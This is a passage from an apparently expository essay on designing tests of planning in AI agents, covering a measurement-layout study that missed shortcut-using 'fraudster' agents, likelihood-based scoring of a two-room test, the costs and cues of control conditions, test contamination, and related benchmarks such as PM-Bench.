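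The fraudsters were designed without object permanence. One passed every task where going to the last-seen place worked and failed the rest. The other passed 95% of the first kind and 25% of the second. Team B credited both with object permanence, describing one as a generally high performer and the other as having a slight bias to the left. In the layout, both got the same object permanence score as the agent that passed every task.

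The battery made this mistake likely. The last-seen rule fails only on some of the chick tasks, where following it can take the agent into lava. Team B's data included 359 cup tasks and 191 grid tasks with a hidden ball, but only 36 such chick tasks. The fraudsters passed 99% and 94% of all tasks. The layout did not record which family a task belonged to or whether the last-seen rule would solve it, so it could not represent a fraudster. The first fraudster failed only on tasks where its rule didn't work, but the layout could represent those failures only as noise or small weaknesses.

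Missing features caused other errors too. One agent tended to fail when a wall was bright green. Team B's layout left out colour, and the team instead diagnosed a slight problem with lava. Another agent could find hidden balls only in the cup tasks. These were the only hidden-ball tasks without platforms, so the diagnosis from the layout was that the agent had trouble with platforms as well as poor object permanence.

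The 75% rests on the researchers' own judgement of how well the descriptions matched. The synthetic agents were also easier subjects than real ones, because Team A specified them as probabilities of passing instead of building programs that could move. Still, this is good evidence that the method can find weaknesses its designers thought of. But it missed both impostors, which is the result that matters for impostor detection. Researchers have since used measurement layouts to study groups of interacting agents, in *Beyond the high score* (2025), and to match AI systems to jobs, in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026).

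### Scoring the two-room test in the same way

Burden and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the tasks that expose impostors. In the two-room test, the tester can get these weights from the table of expected scores by treating each row as a hypothesis and working out how probable the agent's results would be under it.

Suppose every agent slips in 10% of trials. In the new-pairing trials, a planner then chooses correctly 90% of the time, and an agent with conditional associations still gets 50%. If an agent gets 8 out of 10 right, the result favours planning by

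(0.9 / 0.5)⁸ × (0.1 / 0.5)² ≈ 4.4 to 1.

A score of 16 out of 20 gives a ratio of about 19 to 1. Standard and swapped trials do not change the ratio, however many there are, because both agents should score the same on them.

This calculation can only choose among the rows in the table. If the agent uses a shortcut that nobody wrote down, the program will assign the agent to the closest row, as Team B's layout did with the fraudsters. Checking how well the best row fits the agent's results can reveal this. If an agent matches the planner's row except for a cluster of failures in one kind of house, it is probably doing something the tester has not thought of.

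### What the controls cost

Every added condition gives a planner another chance to fail for a reason unrelated to planning. To pass a new-pairing trial, an agent has to remember the box, remember both cupboards, know what a crowbar does, pick up the right key and find its way back. If it manages each step 95% of the time, it succeeds in about 77% of trials. Young children and animals may also get tired or lose interest before finishing six conditions.

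Requiring a pass in several conditions lowers the chance of calling a non-planner a planner but raises the chance of missing a real one. If the test has 80% power in each of three conditions, a real planner passes all three only about half the time (0.8³ = 51%). Raising the chance of passing all three to 80% requires about 93% power in each. For a comparison of 65% with 80%, this increases the number of trials per condition from 56 to 84.

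A control can also introduce a new cue. The coin is on the tray in every trial because, if it were there only when someone had emptied the box, an agent could learn to take a coin whenever it saw one. The person who empties the box is another possible cue, since an agent might learn to take the coin after any visit. In half of the trials with a visitor, the person should take the reward out and then put it back. A planner takes the key if the reward is back in the box and the coin if the box is empty.

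Removing information can mislead the tester in another way. In *The Default Trap*, Li, Ning and Kong (2026) gave language-model agents customer-service tasks with two records to check, in either order. One model checked record A first in 90.9% of runs when its plan said to, in 84.9% with no plan, and in only 0.3% when its plan put record B first. The model followed its plan closely, but the 6-point difference between the first two rates understates the plan's effect because the model usually started with A even without a plan.

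The model's default came largely from the order of the list. In a separate set of 20 tasks, it checked record A first in 96.7% of runs without a plan. When Li and colleagues reversed the list, the figure was 0%.

The memory-removed condition has the same weakness. An agent without its memory might take whichever key comes first on the tray. If that key were usually correct, its score would barely drop, and the tester might conclude that it had never used its memory. Balancing the tray prevents this. The tester can also replace the memory instead of erasing it. Suppose an agent sees the triangular box and is then given the stored state of an agent that saw the square box. If it relies on its memory, it should take the square key.

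Publishing a control can make it less reliable for testing later models. Beyret and colleagues introduced the Animal-AI arena with test tasks that competition entrants could not see in advance. Those tasks are now part of a public library of 900, alongside O-PIAAGETS. Other researchers can easily repeat the experiments, but anyone can also train an agent on the tasks, deliberately or not.

Language models can learn the correct response to a control by reading about it. A model that has read several descriptions of the two-room test may have learned to take the coin when the box has been emptied. This conditional association raises the expected score in the goal-destroyed column from 0% to 100% without any planning. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological tests given to language models, describes a related pattern, in which models score highly on standard tests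 but much worse when researchers modify the tasks.

Keeping the whole test secret would stop others from checking it. A reasonable compromise is to publish the design, the scoring rules and some sample trials, but keep the objects and causal relations in the real trials private. A private version might use magnets, a drain and a float in place of keys, cupboards and a crowbar. The tester can then compare an agent's scores on published and private trials of similar difficulty. If it gets 95% on the published trials and 60% on the private ones, familiarity probably explains much of the higher score. The private trials have to be new each time, because the company that runs a model may keep the text of every test the model takes.

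### Tests that come close

A search of papers published up to December 2026 found no test of AI agents that combines an absent goal, swapped tools and removal trials. Several recent tests have some of these features.

*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tests whether language models remember to carry out intentions later. The model goes through 80 steps of a simulated week, choosing everyday activities while it keeps track of tasks such as taking medicine at 21:00. It has to ignore 74 lures and respond when the scenario changes or cancels a task. The best result was 65.1% on a score that penalises both missed tasks and wrong actions. The cancellations resemble removal trials, but there are only two, and the model never has to choose a tool in advance. All the models faced the same week, so the results may depend partly on that week's tasks.

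*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) gives an agent several groups of tools that do the same job and changes, without warning, which group works. Some copies of each run continue without the change, as a control. After a switch to a group that had never worked before, gpt-5.5 still completed 87% of its turns and gemini-3.5-flash-lite completed 39%. But gpt-5.5 often did so by calling tools from several groups at once. The two-room test blocks that solution by letting the agent take only one object. The agent in Ye's test can also see its task throughout, so the goal is not hidden.

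In *HumanoidToolBench* (2026), a robot has to pick a suitable tool, such as a hook to pull a ball towards it or a long stick to push one beyond its reach. The right tool depends on the goal, but the robot has a written instruction stating the goal when it chooses. *CheeseBench* (2026) gives language models tasks based on published rodent experiments, with a reward number as the only feedback. *PM-Bench* would probably be the easiest of these tests to extend. It could have the model pack one object each morning for a task announced the day before, vary which object is right, and cancel the task on half the days.
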